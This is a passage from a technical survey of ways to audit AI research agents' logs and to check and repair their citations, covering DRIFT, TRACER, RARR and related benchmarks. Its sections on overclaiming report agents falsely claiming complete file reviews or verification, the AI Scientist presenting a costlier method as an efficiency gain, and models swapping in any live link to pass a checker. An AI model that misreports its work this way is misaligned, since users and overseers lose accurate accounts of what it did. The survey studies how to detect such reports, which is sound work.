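| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0 / 18.7 | 26.4 / 21.3 | 32.7 / 25.4 | 60.0 / 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4 / 27.4 | 36.2 / 33.2 | 31.5 / 25.4 | 52.9 / 41.6 |

Over all 1,000 runs, DRIFT's F1 was between 48.4 and 54.9, which was 17 to 33 points higher than the direct prompt's. The coding agents didn't reliably improve on that prompt, so a more elaborate agent isn't enough by itself. DRIFT used about 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the direct prompt, depending on the model.

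The paper's abstract claims gains of up to 30 points in both error localization and first-error accuracy, but only F1 improved by that much. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the auditor correctly identifies the earliest error span:

| Model | Direct prompt | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0% / 1.8% | 8.3% / 3.5% | 14.7% / 2.8% | 34.5% / 7.5% |
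| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% / 5.0% | 22.0% / 6.0% | 24.3% / 7.3% | 29.8% / 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% / 4.8% | 16.7% / 4.8% | 20.8% / 6.0% | 32.2% / 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5% / 8.5% | 19.2% / 10.5% | 18.0% / 8.5% | 27.2% / 9.0% |

Overall, DRIFT found the first error in 20% to 24% of runs, a gain of 4 to 13 points. On the hard runs, it did no better than Claude Code when both used GPT-5.4, and slightly worse than Codex when both used Gemini. A developer using DRIFT to find where a run first went wrong would usually get the wrong span. Some of these misses may come from borderline labels like the one in the snooker run, where a good auditor could choose a later span.

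Newer models still often miss the earliest error in a run. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 33 TELBench runs. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 found the earliest error in 6 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3. After three more requests to challenge their answer and look for evidence they hadn't examined, they found it in 8 and 5. With so few runs, the differences mean little, but both models scored low.

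### The effect of choosing the runs

TELBench includes only runs with an error that the experts could verify from the trajectory. Wang and colleagues excluded runs with missing records or errors whose origin couldn't be verified. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the errors that an auditor would find hardest. The invented Harwick report, for example, copied a misprinted figure from a trade magazine. Nothing in its log shows the misprint, so this error couldn't qualify. *SearchAuditor* (2026) similarly limits its 1,243 failed searches to those where annotators can justify the critical error from the saved run.

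TELBench also has no error-free runs, so an empty list of errors is always wrong, which favors auditors that habitually suspect something. On the essay run, many of the simpler auditors returned an empty list, apparently because the answer was correct. If the scoring gives an empty list zero for precision, DRIFT could gain precision partly by returning fewer of them. The benchmark penalizes false alarms within a run, but it can't measure how often DRIFT would report errors in a run that had none. The full collection contains 900 runs in which the experts found no errors, and testing DRIFT on those would measure this.

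### What a judge misses when it sees only the answer

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured false alarms directly, but in a simulated customer-support desk rather than in web research. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly, and a program then inserted one fault, drawn from six types, into each of 300 copies of its runs. In one type, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the types left the reply to the customer unchanged.

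A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of those four types was involved. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often. Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, subtracts the false alarms:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y(\tau_i) - y(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^0$ is the clean run it came from, and $y$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. For the four types, Δ was zero because the judge received identical text for both runs. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

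Seeing the steps didn't make the judge check the reply, however. In another type of fault, the program added an invented sentence to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The log contained no cancellation, but the judge checked the steps, found them all correct and passed the run. It caught 9 of these 50 faults, including all 8 that used a sentence about a voucher but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three sentences.

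Some of the invented sentences are false claims about the agent's own work, like the claim of verification in the essay run, so giving a judge the log isn't enough. The judge probably also needs a separate instruction to find the action that would make each such claim true. Mohammadi didn't test such an instruction. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, and a stronger one might do better.

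Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which uses planted errors to test judges of research agents, warns against treating success on those errors as proof that a judge is reliable. In Mohammadi's experiment, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the desk, it stopped too early in 13 of 60 episodes, and the judge caught 6 of those 13.

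### Working out what happened before judging the claim

A program can establish some of the facts before a judge reads the claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for agents reviewing collections of files. Their program searched the tool results for lines unique to each file and counted a file as touched if it found at least one. A judge then compared the agent's final account with the lists of touched and untouched files, without reading the log.

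In 1,140 runs with 12 models, the agents failed to touch every file 67.9% of the time. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. These agents missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. The rates come from file reviews and may not apply to web research, but the method could work there. If an agent claims to have read every annual report, a program could list the ones it opened, and a judge could then assess the claim. A claim that something was "independently verified" would be harder to check, because someone would first have to decide what counts as independent.

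In another 27.5% of the incomplete runs, the agent neither claimed a complete review nor mentioned the gap. A claim-by-claim checker would miss this omission because no sentence in the report is false. To catch it, the checker would have to compare the user's request with the log.

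## Exact matching of addresses and quotations: NVIDIA AI-Q and TRACER

Before any judge read an agent's account, Smyth and colleagues' program worked out which files the agent had touched. A program can similarly check whether the exact address or quotation in a citation appears in the log. This check needs no judge and gives the same answer every time.

### AI-Q's register of retrieved sources

AI-Q prepares for this check during the research. NVIDIA describes software that intercepts every tool call and records each address a search tool returns in a register for that session. For documents without a web address, such as a user's own files, the software stores a key like "report.pdf, p.15".

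Once the orchestrator has finished the report, another program compares every citation with the register. It accepts five kinds of match, so that a small change to an address doesn't cost the report a genuine source:

| Match | The program accepts a cited address that |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | is the same as a registered address, with or without standardizing the format |
| Truncation | is the beginning of exactly one registered address |
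| Prefix | is the beginning of a registered address after standardizing the format |
| Child path | lies below a registered address on the same site and has a path of at least two parts |
| Query subset | has the same site and path as a registered address and only some of its parameters |

When a citation fails all five tests, the program deletes it and records a reason. It also deletes shortened links, addresses that end in an ellipsis and a few types of unsafe link. It then renumbers the remaining citations and lists what it kept and what it removed.

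This catches an invented address for Harwick's annual report, or a real one in which the model has changed a digit. But the looser matches can accept pages the agent never opened. If the agent retrieved the operator's "reports/2023" page and cited "reports/2023/output", which may not exist, the citation would pass the child-path rule as NVIDIA describes it. The prefix rule would also accept a link to the operator's home page if the agent had retrieved any page on the site.

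The bigger limitation is that the program never reads the pages. The Harwick agent cited the operator's page for the figure of 412 gigawatt-hours. That page gives no output figures, but the program would keep the citation because the agent had retrieved the page. Matching addresses therefore can't prevent the unsupported citations that Hirsch and colleagues counted in AI-Q's reports.

Deleting a bad citation also leaves its sentence in the report without a source. This could raise the report's factuality score in DEER, which excludes unsourced factual claims from the score. A developer could use the list of removed citations to send those sentences back for another search.

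### Testing addresses without a log

An outside checker has no register, but it can test whether an address loads. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a check that requests each cited address and looks up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The check classes a dead address as stale if the archive has a copy from any date and as hallucinated if it has none.

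The paper tests ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier, on questions from DeepResearch Bench. The share of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The paper concludes that deep research agents invent addresses more often (10.7%) than models with ordinary search (4.8%). But the 10.7% figure covers only two agents, and Gemini's supplied 73% of their combined addresses. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than the average for models with ordinary search.

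Comparing stale and hallucinated addresses can also suggest how a system gets its citations. About two-thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, so it had probably retrieved real pages that later disappeared. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale addresses, which suggests that they generated their dead addresses rather than retrieving them. These four samples were small, with 296 to 402 addresses each.

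The researchers call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but the method can also overcount, because it can't distinguish an invented page from a real one that disappeared without being archived.

They then gave the link checker to three models as a tool and had them correct their own citations on 435 questions:

| Model | Dead addresses before | Dead addresses after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
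| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low because they leave out the 10% to 20% of addresses that the tool labelled "unknown". In the browser audit described earlier, 11% of a sample of unknown addresses were dead. If the same share is dead here, another 1% to 2% of all addresses don't work. The paper's figures for GPT-5.1 are also inconsistent, since a separate breakdown lists 2.4% of its addresses as dead or probably invented.

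GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, kept producing addresses that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still not live.

The researchers didn't test whether the corrected links supported the text. A model can satisfy the checker by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, so a developer using such a tool should check again afterwards that the linked pages support the text.

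A register and a link test catch different faults:

| Citation | AI-Q's register | Link test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented address that leads nowhere | Usually removes it | Flags it |
| Working page that the agent never retrieved | Usually removes it | Passes it |
| Retrieved page that has since gone offline | Keeps it | Flags it |
| Retrieved page that doesn't support the sentence | Keeps it | Passes it |

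### TRACER's evidence records

Quotations allow a closer check than addresses because they identify the passage as well as the page. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and to write a record of its evidence with each sentence. The model can call seven tools, including an image describer, a text reader, a web search and a calculator. Its answers are much shorter than research reports, averaging 2.4 sentences in the full dataset.

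Each record identifies a tool call, gives a piece of text from its output and names one of three relations between that text and the sentence:

- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats the text almost unchanged.
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens the text without adding any reasoning.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from combining, comparing or calculating with the evidence.

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, wrote the training examples from existing logs. Its prompt required the copied text to appear in the tool's output character for character. About two-thirds of the dataset's records are quotations, and a program could do most of the checking for these.

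In the evaluation, however, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked everything, including whether the tool call existed and whether the text came from its output. A program would have been more reliable for those two checks, partly because the prompts number tool calls differently. The prompt for writing records numbers them by step, so a search at the third step of a run is "GoogleSearch_3". The judge's prompt counts calls to each tool separately, so if that was the agent's first search, it would be "GoogleSearch_1", and a judge that followed the prompt literally would reject a correct record.

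After training on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried many answers and got a reward for good ones:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{vqa}} \times R_{\text{trace}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{cite}})$$

$R_{\text{vqa}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{trace}}$ is 1 only if every record passes its checks, and $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the share of tool calls that at least one valid record cites. If the answer is correct and its records are all valid and cite three of its four tool calls, the reward is 1.375. A single invalid record reduces the reward to 0.

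One question was about when a motorcycle maker shown in an image first entered racing. Before reinforcement learning, the model read the text in the image but never cited it. Afterwards, it didn't read the text and still answered correctly.

The test set has 2,550 questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers with fully valid records | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 54.4% | not applicable | 1,569 |
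| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to use the tools | 70.9% | not applicable | 4,949 |
| The same model, trained to write records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |

The paper emphasizes the 23.8-point lead over Gemini, but Gemini had no training on these tasks. The second row is a fairer comparison, with a lead of 7.3 points. Training with records accounts for 2.6 of those points and reinforcement learning for 4.7. Reinforcement learning without any records might have produced some of the 4.7-point gain, but the experiments didn't test this.

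Removing $R_{\text{trace}}$, the part of the reward meant to enforce valid records, lowered the share of answers with fully valid records from 93.6% to 91.7%. This drop is small, probably because $R_{\text{cite}}$ also counts only valid records. Agreement with the reference records fell more, from an F1 of 90.5 to 82.8.

### An exact quotation with a bad inference

Suppose an agent trained this way writes "Harwick generated about 788 gigawatt-hours in 2023" and attaches two records:

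| Tool call | Copied text | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogleSearch_1 | "an installed capacity of 90 megawatts" | Inference |
| Calculator_2 | "788400" | Inference |

The agent multiplied 90 megawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year. The sentence is wrong because capacity is the most the turbines can produce at any moment, and a tidal barrage can't run at full power all year. The meters recorded 142 gigawatt-hours. Comparing strings would not reveal the mistake, because both tool calls took place and both pieces of text match exactly. The arithmetic is also right, so a judge would have to notice that neither piece of text includes how long the turbines ran.

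A quotation can mislead even when the report infers nothing from it. If the trade magazine later printed "We were wrong to report that Harwick generated 412 gigawatt-hours in 2023", the last six words would be an exact substring of the page, but they would state the claim the magazine was retracting. The judge therefore needs to see the text around a quotation as well.

There isn't much evidence yet that requiring quotations reduces unsupported claims. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, tested VerifyAgent, a system that assesses research hypotheses against abstracts of published papers. It must attach a 120-character snippet from an abstract to every claim it marks as supported. The paper describes a check that the snippet isn't empty, but it doesn't describe a program that checks whether the snippet appears in the abstract.

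VerifyAgent had an average hallucination rate of 21.7% over 38 runs, compared with 25.9% over 34 runs for a model that criticized its own work (p = 0.613). Given the reported standard errors, the true difference could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a 12-point increase, so the comparison is inconclusive. A classifier that tested whether the snippets implied the claims also gave the two systems nearly identical scores, 0.338 and 0.340. The systems differed in several ways besides the snippets, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that the snippets caused it.

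### The missing link in ordinary logs

An ordinary log doesn't contain records like TRACER's, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes research agents needlessly hard to audit. The log shows the queries, the pages and the finished text, but not which page the agent relied on for a claim, what it did with a conflicting page, or why it interpreted a result as it did. Repeating the run doesn't recover this information, because the model may make different choices.

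Their example is the AI Scientist, an automated research system asked to make neural network training more efficient. Its new method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. In its paper, the system presented this as improved training efficiency. Evaluators could see the code and measurements but spent hours tracing how the system had reached that conclusion.

Rasheed and colleagues want agents to build a graph of their evidence as they work. It would connect sources, reasoning steps and claims with links labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". They propose four measures for such a graph:

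- **Provenance coverage:** the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness:** the share of citations whose source implies the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency:** the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort:** the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The "contradicts" link would cover a case that TRACER's three relations can't express. If the Harwick agent retrieved both the magazine article and its correction, a TRACER record could cite the article and omit the correction, while a graph could include both. This would be the only conflict among the agent's sources, so a system that didn't report it would score 0 for contradiction transparency.

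Filling in the graph is still difficult. Deciding whether a text supports or contradicts a claim requires the same kind of entailment test that other checkers use. Contradiction transparency also requires a count of all the conflicts in the sources, including any the agent missed. The case against ordinary logs is weaker if the aim is only to check support, because Zhan and colleagues' checker does that without stored links. The checker's main limitation here is that it can't show why the agent chose one source over another.

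It also matters who writes the record. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe their company's research assistant, which keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its reasoning, and the surrounding application observes and logs the agent's actions. The agent has no tool for writing to that log, so the evidence for what it did isn't just its own account. But the log covers only actions and files. A checker could get some of the benefits of both by having the agent name its evidence and comparing what it names with a log the agent didn't write.

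### Whether the agent used the passage

Even a valid record doesn't show that the model based its sentence on the passage. A model can write a fact it learned in training, then look for a page that contains it. TRACER's training examples were written by a model that already had the correct answer, and Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't prove a model relied on the evidence it cites.

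Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) formally defined this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved texts to answer from.) They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the page. If the model already knew the answer and searched for a page that agreed, the citation is a post-rationalization, even though the text is identical.

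One experiment tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to give answers with citations. After the model answered a question, the researchers copied a few words from a cited statement into a different document, which still contained no real evidence for the statement, and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was one that had seemed relevant but hadn't been cited before, and in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random.

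The 57% measures how often the model could be tricked, and only in cases where the new answer repeated the old statement. It is not the share of citations that are unfaithful, though the paper's abstract presents it that way and readers sometimes take it as such.

In a later version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control in which they planted nothing. They subtracted the rate at which the model cited the passage anyway:

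$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The control made a large difference when they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. In the control, with nothing planted, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because they had selected passages that it already cited. With the words planted, it still cited the passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, so that rate by itself is not strong evidence of post-rationalization.

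Khan and Bhuyan's main test used passages that the original answer hadn't cited for the sentence being tested. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman TV episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article was still available. The citation switched in this way for 14.0% of sentences on one set of Wikipedia questions, 14.8% on another and 9.1% on a third, but only 2.9% on questions answered from other web pages.

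Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The experiment could detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. All four models were small and received the same five passages instead of searching for themselves, so the rates may not apply to current research agents.

The planting test also can't show where an answer came from. Qwen may have read Ledger's name in the article and then chosen its citation by looking for matching words. In that case the answer came from the article, even though the model cited something else.

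Removing a passage tests more directly whether the model used it. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that scores the answer and its citations separately from each source's influence. It measures influence by removing the source and checking whether the answer or citations change. But if two pages give the same figure, removing either one may not change the answer, even if the model used both. Yu, Jia and colleagues used a similar test to filter TRACER's training examples, and treated the result as a sign of reliance, not proof.

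*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't establish faithfulness, and uses activation patching, which changes the activity of selected components inside the model to find out which ones affect the citations. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside checkers don't have for most commercial agents.

This doesn't matter much to a reader who only wants to know whether a cited page supports a sentence, but it matters more to a developer trying to prevent further errors. If the model learned the figure of 412 gigawatt-hours in training, removing the trade magazine from its search results won't stop it from writing that figure again.

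## Rewriting unsupported claims: RARR and revision of full reports

Hirsch and colleagues tried to prevent unsupported sentences by changing AI-Q's inputs and instructions before it wrote its report. In post-hoc revision, a program takes the finished report and corrects, qualifies or removes the claims that failed a check.

An early system of this kind, EFEC (2021), rewrote a claim to agree with evidence it had retrieved. But it was trained only on single sentences and tended to compress longer passages into one sentence. *RARR* ("Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision"), by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), adapted the idea to passages of several sentences from any language model.

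### How RARR edits a text

One example in RARR's prompts is a short text about noses, according to which a sleeping person's breathing switches from one nostril to the other about every 45 minutes. RARR processes such a text in five steps:

1. **Questions.** PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions that cover everything in the text, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and RARR pools the questions.
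2. **Evidence.** RARR enters each question into Google Search, divides the first five pages into snippets of four sentences and keeps the most relevant snippet.
3. **Agreement.** PaLM works out how the text and the snippet would each answer the question. Here the text's answer is 45 minutes and the snippet's is about two hours.
4. **Edit.** Because the answers disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and changes them to "2 hours". If the answers had agreed, the text would have stayed as it was. RARR also rejects very large edits.
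5. **Attribution report.** RARR selects up to five snippets that together cover the questions best, and attaches them to the revised text.

Searching with neutral questions helps to avoid finding only pages that repeat the original mistake. One text stated that California produces the most peaches of any US state. When Gao and colleagues used that sentence as the search query, they found an article that supported it. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

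The agreement test prevents edits based on loosely related evidence. Without it, RARR edited a seemingly correct sentence saying that ocean currents had carried a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced the currents with ships' ballast water because the evidence snippet described ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general.

### Attribution and preservation

An editor could get a perfect support score by replacing the whole text with a copy of a retrieved page. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how much of the original text the revision keeps, as well as how much of the revised text has support.

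The first measure, attribution, is the share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, as judged by human annotators:

$$\text{Attr}(y, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A)$$

Here $y$ is the revised text, $n$ is its number of sentences and $A$ is the attribution report. AIS ("attributable to identified sources") is 1 if a reader would accept the statement "According to $A$, $s$", and 0 otherwise.

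The second measure, preservation, compares the revised text with the original text $x$:

$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = I(x, y) \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

$I$ is 1 if the annotators decide that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. An edit that changes 30 characters of a 300-character passage scores 0.90 if it keeps the intent. An edit of any size scores 0 if it loses part of the intent.

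The two measures combine into a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_{AP} = \frac{2 \times \text{Attr} \times \text{Pres}}{\text{Attr} + \text{Pres}}$$

The results below are for PaLM's answers to factual questions. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that can revise its own replies, has a different starting score because it retrieved its own evidence.

| System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined |
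| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

EFEC achieved the highest attribution, largely by discarding text. In one case, it reduced a passage about an Indian pay commission to one sentence that gave only the year the commission was created. RARR corrected the date of the commission's report and kept everything else.

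RARR raised attribution modestly, by 8 points on factual answers, 7 on chains of reasoning and 15 on dialogue. More than half of the sentences in the factual answers still lacked full support afterwards. Gao and colleagues also edited 30 of these answers by hand and reached full attribution while preserving 88% of the text, which shows that much better editing was possible. These results are from 2022 models, and a current model would probably do better with the same procedure.

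Some of RARR's edits agreed with their evidence but still introduced errors, a problem any editor would face. One text correctly said that NBC first broadcast the series *In the Heat of the Night*. RARR found a page advertising repeats on MeTV and changed the channel, which made the sentence false. In another text, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five, so the text contradicted itself.

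RARR also tends to keep claims that it can't find evidence for. Gao and colleagues note that some of these claims need no source, while others are made up and an editor should remove them.

### Editing from the log

If a research agent's log is available, an editor can search the stored pages instead of the web, and RARR's questions and agreement test could work in the same way. A web search may find nothing about a claim because the search was poor, but if a complete log contains nothing about it, the agent had no source for it. RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence, which here would leave most fabrications in the report.

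The log also limits what an editor can correct. In the invented Harwick report, an editor could fix the citation for the barrage's output but not the trade magazine's misprint, because the true figure isn't in the log.

Replacing a citation is the simplest edit, because it doesn't change the wording. *CiteFix* (2025) describes a program that divides an answer into factual points, each ending with its citations. The program compares each point with all the retrieved documents and replaces its citations with the same number of best-matching documents.

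This selection rule always returns a document, even when none of them supports the claim. For an invented figure, it would replace one bad citation with another that might look more convincing. A developer should therefore run the entailment test first and replace citations only for claims that another page supports.

Some systems repair citations without checking whether the sources support the claims. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles, with a program that repairs malformed citations, replaces file names with web addresses, and handles sources that an article mentions but never cites. The paper presents these repairs as a way to raise the automatic citation scores and warns that they don't verify support. Replacing file names helps readers, who can't open them, but a higher score doesn't mean that the article contains fewer unsupported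 claims.

### Editing one fact at a time

RARR looks for disagreements in a whole passage, so it can miss a fact that none of its questions cover. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ARE, a system that splits an answer into clauses and then into atomic facts. For example, it splits "Tom Brady is an American football quarterback who has won six Super Bowl championships" into one fact about his position and another about his titles.

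ARE searches for evidence about each fact, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports the fact, shows that it needs editing, or is irrelevant. ARE keeps supported facts and rewrites those that need editing, here changing six titles to seven. If the evidence is irrelevant, ARE expands the fact into a fuller query and searches again, repeating this until it finds support or reaches a limit. It then puts the edited facts back in their original places.

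This makes it easier to change one detail without rewriting its neighbours. It also distinguishes evidence that contradicts a fact from evidence that is irrelevant to it, which call for different edits. But ARE uses the facts themselves as search queries, the same method that confirmed the outdated claim about Californian peaches. Yan and colleagues argue mathematically that facts make less ambiguous queries than questions do. They assume that a model needs at least two questions to cover each fact, which presupposes much of their conclusion.

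Another approach is to train the model to correct itself. *FineRef* (2026) describes training examples that contain an answer, a reflection on its citation errors and a corrected version. These examples are meant to teach the model to locate individual faulty citations instead of judging the answer as a whole.

### Choosing an edit

The right edit depends on why the claim failed:

| Verdict | Edit |
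| --- | --- |
| The cited page supports the claim | Keep it |
| Another retrieved page supports it | Replace the citation |
| A retrieved page contradicts it | Correct it, or report the disagreement if the pages conflict |
| The pages support only part of it | Qualify it or remove the unsupported part |
| Nothing the agent retrieved supports it | Search again, and delete it if nothing turns up |
| The checker couldn't read the page | Leave it and mark it as unchecked |

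The revision procedure in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* uses newly retrieved evidence and a shorter version of this list. It keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest.

Revising a report requires more detailed verdicts than scoring how well it is supported. Zhan and colleagues' checker uses the same fabrication label for contradicted claims and claims that lack evidence, so an editor can't tell from the label whether to correct a figure or search for a source.

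The choice of edit can matter more to a reader than to the score. Suppose the Harwick report contains this sentence, citing a survey of the basin's depth that doesn't mention money:

> Dredging costs the operator £3 million a year, which is too much for a plant of this size.

The log also contains the minutes of a council meeting, in which the operator estimated that dredging *would* cost between £2 million and £3 million a year. The report has therefore turned an estimate into an actual cost and kept only the higher figure. An editor could respond in at least three ways:

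| Edit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | "The operator estimates that dredging would cost £2 million to £3 million a year", citing the minutes |
| Qualify | "Dredging may be expensive" |
| Delete | The sentence disappears |

Suppose the report has 20 checkable claims and 14 of them are supported, for a score of 0.70. Correcting one unsupported claim raises the score to 15 out of 20, or 0.75, while deleting it raises the score to 14 out of 19, or 0.74. The vague version would also score 0.74 under Zhan and colleagues' extraction rules, because they discard any sentence containing "may".

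If the editor could correct all six unsupported claims, the report would have 20 supported claims out of 20, whereas deleting them would leave 14 out of 14. Both versions would score 1.00, but the second would lack six facts, including the only figure for what dredging costs, so it would be less useful to a reader who wanted to know whether the barrage is worth maintaining. Reporting the number of supported claims next to the score would show the difference.

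Any of the edits could also affect the second half of the sentence. The opinion that £3 million is too much may not hold for £2 million, and if the editor deletes only the cost, "which is too much" no longer refers to anything. RARR left this kind of problem in the Homer Simpson text. An editor should therefore reread the sentences that depend on a changed claim, even if they passed the original check.

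### What happens when programs make these edits

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deletion with two other edits on 916 short texts that a trained detector had flagged. The texts come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied sources, in which people have marked the unsupported passages.

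A program split the texts into 7,926 claims, and a language-model verifier compared each one with the source and marked 3,014 for repair. In one version, the program deleted the marked claims. In another, it tried to replace each one with a passage from the source, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. In the last version, a model first tried to rewrite each claim. If that failed, the program tried to replace the claim, and deleted it if that failed too. The check rejected text containing numbers, dates or names that didn't appear in the source.

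One claim was that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the possible 15-year prison term. Deletion removed both details, while the other methods kept the supported one.

Three language models then judged whether each text contained any unsupported content. The results from one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, were:

| Version | Texts with unsupported content | Claims kept |
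| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 91.4% | 100% |
| Deletion | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Replacement with source text | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Rewriting | 70.5% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the methods in this order, but they disagreed about the size of the effect. Deletion reduced the share of faulty texts by 39 points according to one judge and only 4 according to another. The judges also found unsupported content in most of the texts that people had marked as clean.

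Their agreement on the order is weaker evidence than it seems. A text counted as faulty if a judge flagged anything in it, so a shorter text had fewer chances to fail. Even a judge that flagged sentences at random would tend to favor deletion. Counting unsupported claims per hundred words, or asking people to read the results, would make the comparison fairer.

The measure of kept content also has problems. One claim described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual. The replacement method substituted a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", and the measure counted this as preserved text. This substitution would have failed RARR's test of whether an edit keeps the original intent, but Mulakkayala and colleagues had no human ratings of usefulness or readability.

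The editors also changed 83.5% of the texts that people had marked clean, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these. Verifier errors often caused these changes. Among the flagged claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human labels, 60% didn't overlap with any marked error. False flags are common when most claims are sound, and an automatic editor acts on them without anyone rereading the source.

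Rewriting can turn a correct claim into a false one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against cardiology guidelines and rewrites them until the verifier stops rejecting claims. In an audit of 160 cases, the original claim really was unsupported in 59. The system fully corrected 38 of these, weakened 8 and introduced new errors in 4. In 15 other cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error.

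The verifier flagged no claims in between 96.2% and 98.8% of the final answers. According to the paper, an answer can pass because the system fixed the error, because it made the claim too vague to reject, or because the verifier missed the error. A test of an editor therefore needs a second checker or a human reviewer, since the first checker was already used to determine when to stop editing.

Corrections that involve numbers may need a stronger model. *FRED* (2025) tested models on editing faulty passages using reference documents. GPT-4.1 mini improved general passages considerably but made little progress on financial ones, which the paper attributes to weaker numerical reasoning.

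Models also respond differently to contrary evidence than to no evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It repaired all 33 after seeing evidence that disqualified the claim, but changed none after a response that contained no information. An editor that only asks a model to reconsider may therefore leave fabrications unchanged, because the log contains nothing that contradicts them. The instruction has to specify what to do when evidence is missing.

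### Agents revising their own reports

The texts in these experiments were much shorter than research reports. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tests revision of full reports with a benchmark called MR DRE. Five research agents each wrote reports on 266 questions from three collections, then revised them after one of three kinds of feedback:

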